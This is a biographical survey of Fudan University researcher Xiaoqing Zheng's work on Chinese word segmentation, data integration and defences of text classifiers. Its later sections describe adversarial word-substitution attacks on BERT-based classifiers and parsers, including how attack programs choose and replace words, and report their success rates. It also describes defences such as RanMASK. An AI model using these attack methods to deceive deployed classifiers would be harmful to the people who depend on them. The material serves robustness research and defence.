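# Xiaoqing Zheng: a professional biography of the Fudan University language researcher

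## Education, posts and collaborators

Xiaoqing Zheng (郑骁庆) is a computer scientist and associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he belongs to the natural language processing laboratory. Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers analyse and produce human language. Zheng's main contributions to the field are an early neural network for splitting Chinese text into words, a series of defences that help text classifiers withstand inputs altered to fool them, and methods for aligning large language models (LLMs) through their internal representations. LLMs are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables them to write and answer questions. Aligning them means making them behave as people want, for example helpfully and truthfully.

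On Fudan's website, Zheng lists a doctorate in computer science from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, then the post at Fudan, a stay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as an International Faculty Fellow, and a visit to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Xiaoqing Zheng*, a speaker profile on the conference-talk site Underline, lists the same posts. Neither biography gives dates. His dated papers help narrow down when he held each post, but only by inference, because a paper shows roughly where he worked when it came out, not when he arrived or left.

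Several other researchers publish under the same name. The computer science bibliography dblp has a *Xiaoqing Zheng* page for papers it has not yet matched to a person. There, a 2026 article on industrial defect detection is listed directly above one by Changze Lv, a regular co-author of the Fudan researcher. Zheng's Fudan email address, which appears on both the official biography and the paper that came out of the MIT fellowship, identifies the researcher more reliably than the name does.

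### Zhejiang University

Zheng probably received the doctorate in mid-2006 or later. In July 2006, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Query Optimization Approach for Semantic Database Grid*, gave their address as the Grid Computing Lab of Zhejiang's College of Computer Science. Zheng was still a doctoral candidate, with a master's degree in management science and engineering from 2003. No source gives the year of the doctorate or names the supervisor. Zhaohui Wu, a professor in the college, is the most likely supervisor, having co-authored all four of Zheng's papers from 2006 and 2007, but Huajun Chen, a more junior member of staff, also co-authored all four.

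None of this early work concerned language. Two of the 2006 papers on the publication list Fudan University hosts are about trust between software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf and must decide which other programs to rely on. One develops a composite model of trust, and the other a probabilistic way to evaluate it.

The other two are about databases. A database system can usually answer a question in many ways, for instance by combining its tables in a different order, and some take far longer than others. A query optimiser picks a fast one. Zheng and colleagues designed an optimiser for DartGrid II, a system that joined databases in different places so that people could query them together. They argued that the choice is harder there than in an ordinary distributed database, because each member database runs independently and has its own design. *Towards Semantic e-Science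 for Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2007) addresses this kind of problem in traditional Chinese medicine, where information and online services had multiplied, and their volume and variety made it hard for researchers to use them together. Zheng was the third of its eleven authors.

### The move to Fudan and the MIT fellowship

That medicine paper, published in May 2007, still gives Zheng the same affiliation as the Zhejiang authors. *SPARQL Query Mediation for Data Integration* (Zheng, Li and Madnick, 2012), a working paper dated November 2011 on its inner cover, places him in Fudan's School of Computer Science. He most likely moved between those two dates, though he may have moved earlier, since journals often print an address that an author has already left. No source gives a date for a promotion.

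Zheng spent the fellowship at what he calls MIT's Information Technology Group. His two co-authors on the working paper, Stuart Madnick and Xitong Li, were both at the Sloan School of Management, MIT's business school. MIT Sloan (2018) describes its International Faculty Fellows programme as a semester of teaching and research development for staff of partner institutions abroad. The programme began in 1996 and had taken more than 400 people by 2018. The name of Zheng's fellowship and his co-authors' affiliation suggest that he was part of this programme. If so, he already held the Fudan post when he went.

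The most likely period is 2010 to 2011. The working paper cites a talk at an MIT seminar on 9 December 2010 and web pages its authors consulted in April and July 2011. But any of the three authors could have supplied the reference to the talk, so it does not show that Zheng attended.

The three worked on a problem that arises when somebody queries several data sources at once and the sources follow different conventions. Suppose one shop's database lists a camera at 700 and another's lists it at 120. A program that compares only the numbers will rank the second shop as cheaper. But if the first price is in yuan and the second in US dollars, then at seven yuan to the dollar the first camera costs only 100 dollars, which makes the first shop cheaper. Zheng and colleagues discuss the same problem with prices, and point out that even "dollars" may mean American or Hong Kong dollars, and that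 the figure may or may not include tax and shipping.

Their setting was the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data in a form that programs can link together and query. Its standard format, RDF, stores each fact as a thing, a property and a value, such as a river, its length and a number. SPARQL is the query language for this data. *Data Integration*, Zheng's Fudan University page about the project, explains that the value is often a bare number, without its unit or format, on the assumption that every reader will know what is meant. That assumption is unsafe on the open web. In one of the working paper's examples, a user looks for countries with an economy larger than 50 trillion yuan and types 50. The source records the figures in single US dollars, so the query searches for economies above 50 dollars and returns almost every country.

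The remedy was to have each side declare its conventions once. A user states, for instance, that money is in US dollars and in thousands, and someone makes a similar statement for each data source. A program called a context mediator intercepts every query, compares the two declarations and rewrites the query to include the necessary conversions. Each convention has its own conversion function, which takes the source's setting, the user's setting and a value, and returns the equivalent value. The mediator can chain these functions. If a source counts in units of 10,000 yuan and a user counts in thousands of dollars, a recorded 7 is 70,000 yuan, or 10,000 dollars at the same exchange rate, and the user sees 10.

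The mediator has to convert values in both directions. When a user asks for rivers longer than 50 kilometres and the source records metres, the mediator changes the condition to 50,000 metres, then converts the resulting lengths back to kilometres. Conversion is harder when a query compares the profits of companies with those of their overseas branches, using separate American, Japanese and Chinese sources. The conversion needed depends on which source supplies each number, which is known only as the query runs.

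A new source can join without any change to the mediator or to its own data, as long as somebody declares its conventions. Zheng and his co-authors built the system and tried it on real data from the CIA Factbook and from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, but they reported no measurements of speed or accuracy. They also acknowledged that the basic idea might not be new. It came from Context Interchange, a long-running project on which Madnick had published in 1999, and they applied it to linked RDF data. The Chinese half of the Fudan University page gives an efficiency gain of more than 75% from using RDF instead of conventional relational tables, but doesn't describe the experiment behind the figure.

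### From databases to neural networks

Zheng's other papers from these years cover varied topics. Fudan University's list includes a 2010 paper on a travel portal, a 2011 paper Zheng wrote alone on adding uncertainty to two kinds of formal logic, and a 2012 paper on a method for extracting data from web pages. Most of the listed papers from 2013 onward are about language, starting with the paper on splitting Chinese text into words with a neural network.

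Zheng's later work builds on a few ideas from neural networks. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a character or word inside a network. Training adjusts these numbers, and characters that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar lists. A representation, or hidden state, is the pattern of numbers that a network computes at one of its layers as it processes a text. The word "bank" may have a single embedding, but a network will usually compute one representation for it in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. Zheng addressed this difference fairly directly in 2016 and 2017, in papers on word and character embeddings that vary with context.

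Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a laboratory might fine-tune a general language model on film reviews to teach it to tell positive reviews from negative ones. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and many researchers outside the largest companies work with language models this way.

### The Fudan laboratory and Xuanjing Huang

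Zheng is one of seven teachers listed by the Fudan NLP Lab and is an associate professor, as are Yaqian Zhou and Zhongyu Wei. Xuanjing Huang, Xipeng Qiu and Qi Zhang are professors, and Tao Gui holds a pre-tenure associate post. Huang, who heads the lab, received a doctorate from Fudan in 1998 and was a visiting scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from 2008 to 2009.

These dates come from Huang's own page. Huang works on natural language processing and large language models, reports more than 200 papers, and was a programme co-chair of EMNLP 2021, one of the field's main conferences.

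Zheng can supervise doctoral students, according to the Chinese part of his official biography. He also notes there that the school has a new Chinese name, roughly the School of Computational Intelligence and Innovation, although the English part still uses "School of Computer Science". His stated aims are now to get machines to work efficiently with people through language and to build systems closer to biology. The second aim explains his 2023 and 2024 papers on spiking neural networks, which pass signals as brief pulses, as nerve cells do.

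Zheng's collaboration with Huang seems to have started well after Zheng's arrival. The first joint paper on Zheng's list dates from 2019 and concerns dialogue systems that can express a chosen emotion. The collaboration then grew quickly. In May 2026, Zheng's page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics research, showed 26 papers with Huang out of about 35. Zheng's other senior colleagues in the laboratory appear there only once or twice each. All seven of the laboratory's teachers co-wrote a 2021 paper on a toolkit for testing how NLP models handle altered text. The count of 26 doesn't show how closely Huang worked on each paper, since the head of a laboratory may join many of its projects in a general role.

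### The visit to UCLA

Zheng was a visiting researcher with UCLA's natural language processing and machine learning groups. No source gives the date of the visit or the name of a host. The best clue to both is a set of nine papers that Zheng published with UCLA researchers Kai-Wei Chang and Cho-Jui Hsieh between 2020 and 2023. Each of them co-wrote eight of the papers, most of which are about defending text classifiers against altered words.

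Chang joined UCLA in 2017, according to *Kai-Wei Chang*, a profile from UCLA's Samueli engineering school. If Chang hosted the visit, it happened no earlier than 2017. It could have come shortly before the first joint papers in 2020, or later, growing out of work already begun remotely.

### Reading the author lists

In computer science, the person named first on a paper usually did most of the work. The corresponding author takes responsibility for the paper and often supervised the students who wrote it. Many publication lists mark the corresponding author with an asterisk. The list at Fudan University has no key, but the asterisks beside Zheng's name almost certainly mean this.

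On that reading, Zheng's role changed around 2018. He is the first or only author of 12 of the 15 papers from 2006 to 2017, including the one on splitting Chinese text into words. He is first author of only two of the 36 papers from 2018 to 2024, but his name has the asterisk on 31 of them. The 2024 paper on aligning language models with human preferences is typical. Wenhao Liu is the first of its ten authors, Zheng is ninth with an asterisk, and Huang is last. Liu probably did the largest share of the work and Zheng probably supervised it, but we can't tell from the order of names whose idea it was.

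The two exceptions are a 2020 paper on ways to mislead programs that analyse sentence structure, and a 2023 paper, which Zheng wrote alone, on a logic programming language for building dialogue systems. The 2023 paper is closer to his 2011 logic paper than to most of what he was publishing with students at the time.

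## Splitting Chinese text into words with a neural network

Zheng moved from data integration to language with *Deep Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation and POS Tagging* (Zheng, Chen and Xu, 2013). The three researchers, all at Fudan, wanted to know whether a neural network could split Chinese sentences into words without people first choosing which clues it should use.

### Why Chinese needs segmentation

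Written Chinese has no spaces between words. A word may be one character or several, so a program that works with words has to find the boundaries first, and the same characters can often be divided in more than one way. *Unsupervised Word Segmentation with Bi-directional Neural Language Model* (Wang, Li and Zheng, 2021) gives two sentences that begin with the same four characters, where only the end of the sentence shows which division is right. In 我从小学唱歌 ("I started learning to sing when I was young"), the characters 从小学 form the words 从小 ("from childhood") and 学 ("learn"). In 我从小学毕业 ("I graduated from primary school"), they form 从 ("from") and 小学 ("primary school").

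Part-of-speech (POS) tagging labels each word as a noun, verb, adverb and so on. *Character-based Joint Segmentation and POS Tagging for Chinese using Bidirectional RNN-CRF* (Shao, Hardmeier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example 夏天太热 ("summer is too hot"), in which 夏天 is a noun, 太 an adverb and 热 an adjective. A program that splits text into words before tagging them carries its segmentation mistakes into the tagging. Many researchers therefore do both at once, which also lets the program use parts of speech to help find the words.

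The classic segmentation method finds the longest dictionary word that fits, then moves on to the rest of the sentence. In *Chinese Word Segmentation*, a review of work from 2007 to 2017, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2019) put the method's F-score at about 80 or higher. The F-score combines precision (the share of a program's words that are right) with recall (the share of the true words that it finds), and 100 is perfect. The method's main weakness is words missing from the dictionary.

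By 2013 the best systems learned from text that people had segmented, but they relied on hand-designed features. A feature is a simple fact about the text, such as "this character is 学 and the one before it is 小". Researchers chose the patterns for these features by intuition and trial and error, and the program learned how much weight to give each feature. One successful design from 2010 used six patterns: the previous character, the current one, the next one, and the three pairs they form.

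Each pattern produces a separate feature for every character or pair that fits it, so the models grew large. Two of the systems Zheng and colleagues compared with their own had more than three million parameters, the adjustable numbers a program learns. Zheng's team argued that such models take a long time to train and easily overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of their training text. Adding POS tagging makes these problems worse, because the program needs more features and has many more combinations of labels to search.

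### From characters to tags

The 2013 method treats segmentation as labelling, as Nianwen Xue had proposed in 2003. Each character receives one of four tags: B if it begins a word, I if it is inside one, E if it ends one, and S if it is a word by itself. In the paper's example, 狗蹲在墙角 ("A dog sits in the corner"), the words are 狗 (dog), 蹲 (sits), 在 (in) and 墙角 (corner), so the correct tags are S S S B E. To tag parts of speech at the same time, the authors combined these tags with part-of-speech tags. For instance, one tag marks a single-character verb phrase, and another marks the first character of a longer verb phrase.

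The network scores the tags for one character at a time:

1. It looks up the embeddings of the character and of the two characters on either side, each 50 numbers long. Special symbols fill the gaps at the start and end of a sentence.
2. It joins the five embeddings into one list of 250 numbers.
3. It passes this list to 300 hidden units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the 250 numbers and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
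4. It combines the 300 results into one score for each possible tag.

Picking the highest-scoring tag for each character separately would not work well, because the tags depend on each other. An E cannot follow an S, for example, since a word has to begin before it can end. In the two sentences about singing and primary school, the five-character window around 从 contains the same text, so the network gives 从 the same scores, although the right tag is B in the first and S in the second. The window around 小 reaches one character further and differs between the sentences. If the network tags 小 as E, then 从 has to be B.

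The system handles this with transition scores, one for each pair of tags that might stand next to each other. Training should give sensible pairs high scores and impossible ones low scores. The score of a whole sentence is then:

s(c, t) = Σ [ A(tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ) + f(tᵢ | i) ], summed over i = 1 to n

Here c is a sentence of n characters and t is a sequence of tags for it. The term f(tᵢ | i) is the network's score for tag tᵢ at character i, and A(tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ) is the score for the transition from the previous tag to tᵢ. For the first character, A is a separate score for starting a sentence with that tag.

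The system outputs the sequence with the highest total. With four tags, a five-character sentence already has 1,024 possible sequences, and each extra character multiplies the number by four. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard search method, avoids trying them all. It moves through the sentence from left to right and, at each character, keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in each of the four tags.

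### The training rule

The embeddings, the network's weights and the transition scores all start as small random values, and training adjusts them on sentences that people have segmented. The existing method, maximum likelihood, turns the sentence score into a probability by comparing the correct sequence with every other possible one, then changes the parameters to raise that probability. Even with shortcuts, this comparison requires many exponentials, which are slow to compute and can produce numbers too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Programmers can prevent the overflow with a standard fix, subtracting the largest exponent first, so speed is the stronger reason to replace the method.

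Zheng and colleagues compared the correct sequence with only the sequence that scores highest under the current parameters. If the two match, nothing changes. Otherwise, the rule raises the scores used by the correct sequence and lowers those used by the other. In the paper's example, the network's highest-scoring sequence for 狗蹲在墙角 is S B E B E, which wrongly joins 蹲 and 在 into one word.

| Character | Correct tag | Network's tag | Change in tag scores |
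|---|---|---|---|
| 狗 | S | S | none |
| 蹲 | S | B | S up 1, B down 1 |
| 在 | S | E | S up 1, E down 1 |
| 墙 | B | B | none |
| 角 | E | E | none |

The transition scores change in the same way. The correct sequence moves from S to S twice, from S to B once and from B to E once. The network's sequence moves from S to B once, from B to E twice and from E to B once. The S-to-S score therefore goes up by 2, while the B-to-E and E-to-B scores each go down by 1. B-to-E falls even though it is correct for 墙角, because the network used it one more time than the correct sequence does. The S-to-B score does not change, because that move appears once in each sequence. The paper's main text lists S-to-B among the scores that fall, but a footnote gives its net change as zero.

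These numbers set the direction of the adjustment, but the steps are much smaller. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, calculates how each weight and embedding contributed to the tag scores. The program then adjusts each of them at a learning rate of 0.02.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the authors tested different settings on part of the Penn Chinese Treebank, a collection of text that linguists have segmented and labelled. They trained on 1,529 sentences and tested on another 168. A window of three characters gave the best results, probably because most Chinese words are shorter than that. But they used a window of five in the later experiments, because those had more training text and because they wanted more context around each character when learning embeddings from unlabelled text. The number of hidden units made little difference once it was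 large enough.

They also compared the two training methods. After five passes through the data, the new rule was almost as accurate as maximum likelihood (an F-score of 91.19 against 91.24) and took about 15% less time (754 seconds instead of 886).

For the second experiment, the authors used treebank data from the third SIGHAN Bakeoff, a 2006 segmentation contest. They followed its "closed test" rules, under which systems learn only from the supplied training text. The network's F-score was 92.59. The five earlier systems in the comparison scored between 91.70 and 93.30, and four of them did better than the network. The network was weakest on words that had not appeared in training, finding 64.24% of them, while the system with the highest F-score found 70.70%. The authors point out that several of the other systems used outside resources, such as a hand-made list of character types.

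The third experiment added 325 MB of unlabelled news text from the Chinese website Sina. The authors first replaced the middle character in short runs of this text and trained a network to score each original at least one point higher than its altered version. This training took about two weeks. They then put the resulting embeddings into the segmenter and kept them fixed while the rest of the network trained. If "dog" and "cat" have similar embeddings, and "sit" and "lie" do too, what the segmenter learns from "A dog sits in the corner" can carry over to "A cat lies in the corner".

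| Task and system | Word F-score | Unseen words found (%) | POS F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, best earlier system | 93.30 | 70.70 | – |
| Segmentation, network | 92.59 | 64.24 | – |
| Segmentation, network with Sina embeddings | 94.57 | 70.12 | – |
| Joint task, best earlier system | 97.30 | – | 92.50 |
| Joint task, network | 93.83 | 68.21 | 90.79 |
| Joint task, network with Sina embeddings | 95.23 | 72.38 | 91.82 |

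The Sina embeddings raised the network's segmentation score by 1.98 points and the share of unseen words it found by nearly six percentage points. The network outscored all five earlier segmenters, but only by using text that is not allowed in the closed test. It still scored below the best earlier system on the joint task, though the comparison is inexact because the two used different versions of the treebank.

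The network's clearest advantages were its small size and speed. It had about 470,000 parameters and processed the test data in 138 seconds. Two older systems, with 3.1 and 3.8 million parameters, took 1,669 and 2,382 seconds. Some of the difference in speed may come from how the programs were written.

### What was new, and what later researchers made of it

Most of the design came from *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*, a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who had developed it for English. They had already combined embeddings, a window, transition scores and the Viterbi search, and pretrained their embeddings on damaged text. Zheng and colleagues adapted their training rule from Michael Collins, who in 2002 had used the same kind of correction to train a simpler statistical tagger without a neural network. They used it to supply the signal for backpropagation,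 but didn't prove that the combined method settles on a solution. They also fed the network characters, where most earlier work had used words, and believed they were among the first to apply deep learning to Chinese segmentation.

Zhao and colleagues credited the 2013 paper with first showing that deep learning was feasible for Chinese segmentation, but they put its accuracy at about the level of Xue's 2003 system and far below the best of the older methods. They saw the design as essentially a tagger from 2005 with a simple neural network in place of its statistical model. They also doubted that neural networks saved much work on this task, since the useful features were only short runs of characters or words.

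Their comparison on a Peking University data set supports the point about accuracy. Under closed-test conditions, the best older systems scored 95.4, while the 2013 network scored 92.4 when another group reran it. Neural systems took four more years to catch up. A 2014 model with a finer treatment of transitions reached 93.5. In 2015, a team including Zheng's Fudan colleagues Xipeng Qiu and Xuanjing Huang replaced the 2013 paper's fixed view of the text with a network that carries information along the sentence, which scored 94.3 in a later rerun. In *Neural Word Segmentation Learning for Chinese* (2016), Cai and Zhao dropped the window altogether, scored whole candidate segmentations and reached 95.2. A faster version matched the older systems' 95.4 in 2017. Zhao and Cai helped build some of the leading systems of both kinds, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

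Shao and colleagues kept the 2013 design's four boundary tags, combined POS labels, transition scores and Viterbi search. They replaced the window with a network that processes the whole sentence in both directions, and scored 94.38 on the joint task. The 2013 network's comparable score was 91.82, on a different version of the treebank.

### The papers that followed

Zheng next applied the approach to parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *Character-Based Parsing with Convolutional Neural Network*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2015) started from single characters and scored every stretch of a sentence for how likely it was to form a phrase. Their F-score of 84.22 was just short of the best published result, 84.43. It fell to 81.78 when they first used the 2013 system to split the text into words and tag them.

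Two later papers dealt with characters and words that have several meanings. *Context-Specific and Multi-Prototype Character Representations* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2016) gave a character a separate embedding for each kind of context it appears in, and *Learning Context-Specific Word/Character Embeddings* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2017) extended this to words. In the 2017 tests, the segmentation score rose from 92.15 with random starting embeddings to 93.26 with one pretrained embedding per character and 94.03 with several. The highest of these scores is still below the 94.57 from 2013, apparently on the same contest data.

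*Incremental Graph-based Neural Dependency Parsing* (Zheng, 2017) links each word to the word it depends on, then uses the resulting tree to reconsider the links. On Chinese text that people had already split into words, this raised the share of correct links from 82.97% to 89.42%, slightly above the best competing parser's 89.30%. In 2020, Zheng studied how altered sentences cause errors in such parsers.

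The latest segmentation paper, published in a journal in 2022 after the 2021 preprint, uses no training text segmented by humans. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict sentences from both directions, then chose the division into words that made each sentence most probable. Their best F-scores on four Chinese data sets ranged from 81.2 to 83.9. They estimated that the highest score achievable in practice was about 84.8, because the data sets' creators followed different rules about what counts as a word.

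## Defending text classifiers against altered words

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. One classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labels the review "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive. If someone changes "spend" to "expend", the classifier labels it negative, although the meaning is the same. An input deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example. This one comes from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, who also got a negative label by misspelling "worthwhile" as "w0rthwhile".

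Fudan University lists nine papers that Zheng wrote with Cho-Jui Hsieh or Kai-Wei Chang of UCLA, or with both. Seven are about adversarial examples. Hsieh co-wrote all seven, and Chang co-wrote all but the first. The other two are a 2020 paper on parsing across languages, written with Chang but not Hsieh, and a 2023 paper on working out what sentences mean without hand-labelled examples, written with both.

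### Attacks on a parser

Zheng's work with Hsieh began with parsing. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) attacked a dependency parser, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Earlier attacks had mostly targeted systems that judge meaning. The team tested whether changing a few words could also cause a parser to make errors without changing the sentence's grammar. In one example, changing "stock" to "exchange" in a sentence about "the futures and stock markets" caused four wrong links.

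Their attack program first finds the words that most affect the parser's output. It uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the sentence, and keeps only those with the same part of speech. In the strongest version, the program could read the parser's internal numbers and change up to 15% of the words. It caused at least one new error in 77% of the test sentences, changing 2.4 words on average. The share of correct links fell from 95.5% to 80.4%. Wrong links attached directly to a changed word did not count as errors.

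The 77% figure is the worst case. It fell to 51% when the program had no access to the parser's internal workings, and to 64% for a parser that took characters instead of whole words as input. Three postgraduates with parsing experience also checked 100 sentences altered by the stronger method, and judged that 20 broke the rules because they no longer had their original grammar.

The team then added altered sentences to the parser's training data. This raised its accuracy under the strongest attack from 80.4% to 88.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary sentences by less than half a point. But it worked only when the added sentences came from the same kind of attack. Adding sentences from the weaker attack raised accuracy under the strongest attack to just 80.8%.

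Zheng and his students applied similar training to grammar correction in 2020 and to Chinese spelling correction in 2021. He also co-wrote two papers in 2021 about testing models. In one, he worked with Hsieh and Chang to study why an input made to fool one classifier often fools another. They searched for a group of models whose adversarial examples would fool almost all the others, then turned those examples into general word-replacement rules that developers can use to diagnose a model. The other paper introduced TextFlint, the Fudan laboratory's joint toolkit, which can alter texts in many ways, run attacks and test a model on particular kinds of text. The team used it for more than 67,000 evaluations.

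### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Adding adversarial examples to the training data can't cover every possible substitution. If each word in a 20-word review has eight possible synonyms, the review has about 12 billion billion versions, too many to train on. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, including Hsieh and Chang, addressed this in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2021) by training on blends of words.

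The method works on the words' embeddings:

1. For each word in a training sentence, the program collects the word's synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms.
2. It draws a random weight for each of these words from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to produce weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each embedding by its weight and adds the results. The mixture replaces the original word's embedding.
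4. It adjusts the weights in three small steps, each time towards a mixture that makes the classifier more likely to be wrong.
5. It trains the classifier to give the correct label for the mixtures from every step.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers instead of the 300 that most of the paper's models used. Let "spend" be (1.0, 0.2), "expend" (0.6, 0.8) and "use" (0.2, 0.4), with random weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first number of the mixture is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72, and the second is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.42. The classifier receives (0.72, 0.42), which lies between the three embeddings and doesn't belong to any real word. If it learns to give the right answer throughout this region, it should also do so at the corners, where the real synonyms are.

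A setting called α controls how even the weights are. In an earlier version of the paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) explain that a single synonym gets all the weight when α is zero, as in an ordinary word swap, and that the result is a plain average of all the synonyms when α is infinite.

The trained classifier mixes words at test time too. It makes 16 randomly mixed copies of each input and averages its predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. Training therefore has to include synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker has already changed "spend" to "expend", the classifier will mix "expend" with its own synonyms, some of which may not be synonyms of "spend".

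The authors tested an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, on film reviews from the IMDB website. The strongest attack cut an undefended LSTM's accuracy from 89.6% to 0.2%. With the new defence, accuracy was 87.5% on unaltered reviews and 82.8% under attack. Adding adversarial examples to the training data instead gave only 32.0% under the same attack. On AGNEWS, a collection of news articles in four categories, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 11.9% to 89.4%. It helped less with BERT on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, raising accuracy under attack from 19.9% to 62.7%.

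The authors also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a different network on IMDB. Accuracy under the strongest attack fell by 45 points without the synonyms of synonyms, by 34.6 without the search for harmful mixtures, and by only 9.4 without averaging several copies.

In the main tests, though, the attacker and the defender used the same list of synonyms, while a real attacker can use any list. The method also does not calculate how many changes a particular text is sure to withstand, a guarantee called a certificate.

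### Hiding most of the words

In their 2023 paper, Zeng and three Fudan colleagues, including Zheng and Xuanjing Huang, tried to remove both weaknesses. Their method, RanMASK, hides a large share of the words in a text at random and has a classifier label what is left. It repeats this many times, hiding different words each time, and chooses the most common label. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa suit the method because they were trained to fill in hidden words.

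The defender does not need to know which synonyms the attacker uses. An altered word, whether a synonym or a misspelling, can affect only the copies where it is visible. If few copies show an altered word, the attacker cannot change enough votes to overturn a clear majority. This makes certified robustness possible, which is a guarantee that no change up to a given size alters the model's answer. Here the guarantee holds with a stated level of statistical confidence.

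The first step is to work out how many copies will show an altered word. For a text of h words, with k left visible and d altered, the share is:

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In a text of 40 words with 4 left visible and 2 altered, the first altered word has a 36/40 chance of being hidden. If it is hidden, the second has a 35/39 chance. Both are hidden in (36 × 35)/(40 × 39), or about 81%, of the copies, so Δ is about 0.19.

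The classifier's answer is safe if:

p − βΔ > 0.5

The term p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies of the original text that get the correct label. β is the same share among copies that show at least one position the attacker will alter. βΔ is therefore the share of votes that are correct but that the attacker could overturn. If more than half of all votes are still correct without these, the attacker cannot change the answer.

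Suppose the classifier labels 4,500 of 5,000 copies correctly. A standard statistical test then gives 95% confidence that the true share is at least 0.893, which is the value of p. The authors set β to the observed share, 0.9. With two altered words, the left side of the condition is 0.893 − 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.72, so the text passes. It still passes with five altered words, at 0.51, but fails with six, at 0.45, so the method would certify this text against changes to any five words.

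The choice of β is open to question. The paper reports that β was very close to the overall share of correct labels when averaged over randomly chosen positions. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. If a review is positive mainly because of the word "love", copies that show "love" will get the correct label more often than the rest, and β for that word will be above the average. Setting β to 1, its highest possible value, avoids the problem but reduces the guarantee in the example above from five words to four. The published figures use the overall share as an approximation of β, so some of them may be too high for an attacker who targets such words.

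The authors certified 1,000 texts from AGNEWS and 1,000 from SST2, a collection of single sentences labelled as positive or negative. The table shows the number of altered words that at least half of the texts could withstand, counting misclassified texts as failures.

| Share of words hidden | AGNEWS accuracy (%) | AGNEWS words certified | SST2 accuracy (%) | SST2 words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
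| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

News articles suit the method because many of their words indicate the topic, and a few of these usually remain visible. The sentiment of a short review, however, may depend on one word. When 90% of the words are hidden, that word is usually among them, and the classifier does no better than chance. Certifying two words on SST2 lowered accuracy by about ten points.

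The calculation ignores meaning, which is a deeper problem for sentiment classification. A certificate for one word covers a change from "intact" to "ruined" as well as one from "intact" to "untouched", but a classifier should change its answer in the first case. A good classifier therefore cannot have this kind of certificate for a text whose sentiment depends on a single word.

A later masking defence, *MaskPure* (2024), certified robustness to at most two altered words on AGNEWS by the same measure, compared with five for RanMASK. It reached its maximum with 60% of words hidden instead of 90%, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair.

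### One test for all the defences

Researchers had tested these defences against different attacks, with different limits on what the attacker could do. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), including Zheng, Hsieh and Chang, compared them under one set of rules. The benchmark could include RanMASK because Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) had posted a first version of the masking paper, under the same title, that May.

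Every defence protected the same BERT model. An attacker could try up to 50 synonyms for each word and change up to 30% of the words in a news article, or 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews. The altered text also had to stay close to the original in meaning, as measured by another model. Defenders could not see the attacker's synonym list.

The table gives some of the results for TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces words with synonyms. Data augmentation adds adversarial examples to the training data. SAFER, from 2020, labels many copies of a text in which random synonyms replace the original words. FreeLB makes small, harmful changes to the embeddings during training, and FreeLB++ is the benchmark team's version of it.

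| Defence | AGNEWS, unaltered (%) | AGNEWS, attacked (%) | IMDB, unaltered (%) | IMDB, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

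Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble did far worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in the original paper. Much of the gap came from the synonym list. When the method used the attacker's list, its accuracy under attack on AGNEWS rose from 28.7% to 44.9%. Zhou and colleagues had also tested their method with separate lists, on older kinds of network, and still found it 30.6 points better than adversarial training on AGNEWS. On BERT, it was almost ten points worse than data augmentation, although data augmentation relied on advance knowledge of the attack.

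The original FreeLB kept its changes to the embeddings very small. To make FreeLB++, Li and colleagues removed that limit and let the changes build up over more steps, 30 for AGNEWS and 10 for IMDB, so that the model trained on a wider range of harmful inputs. FreeLB++ beat every other defence against TextFooler and also improved accuracy on unaltered text. Against BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to find replacement words, it scored 41.8% on AGNEWS, below RanMASK's 49.5%. Even the best defence in the table left the classifier wrong on about half of the attacked texts.

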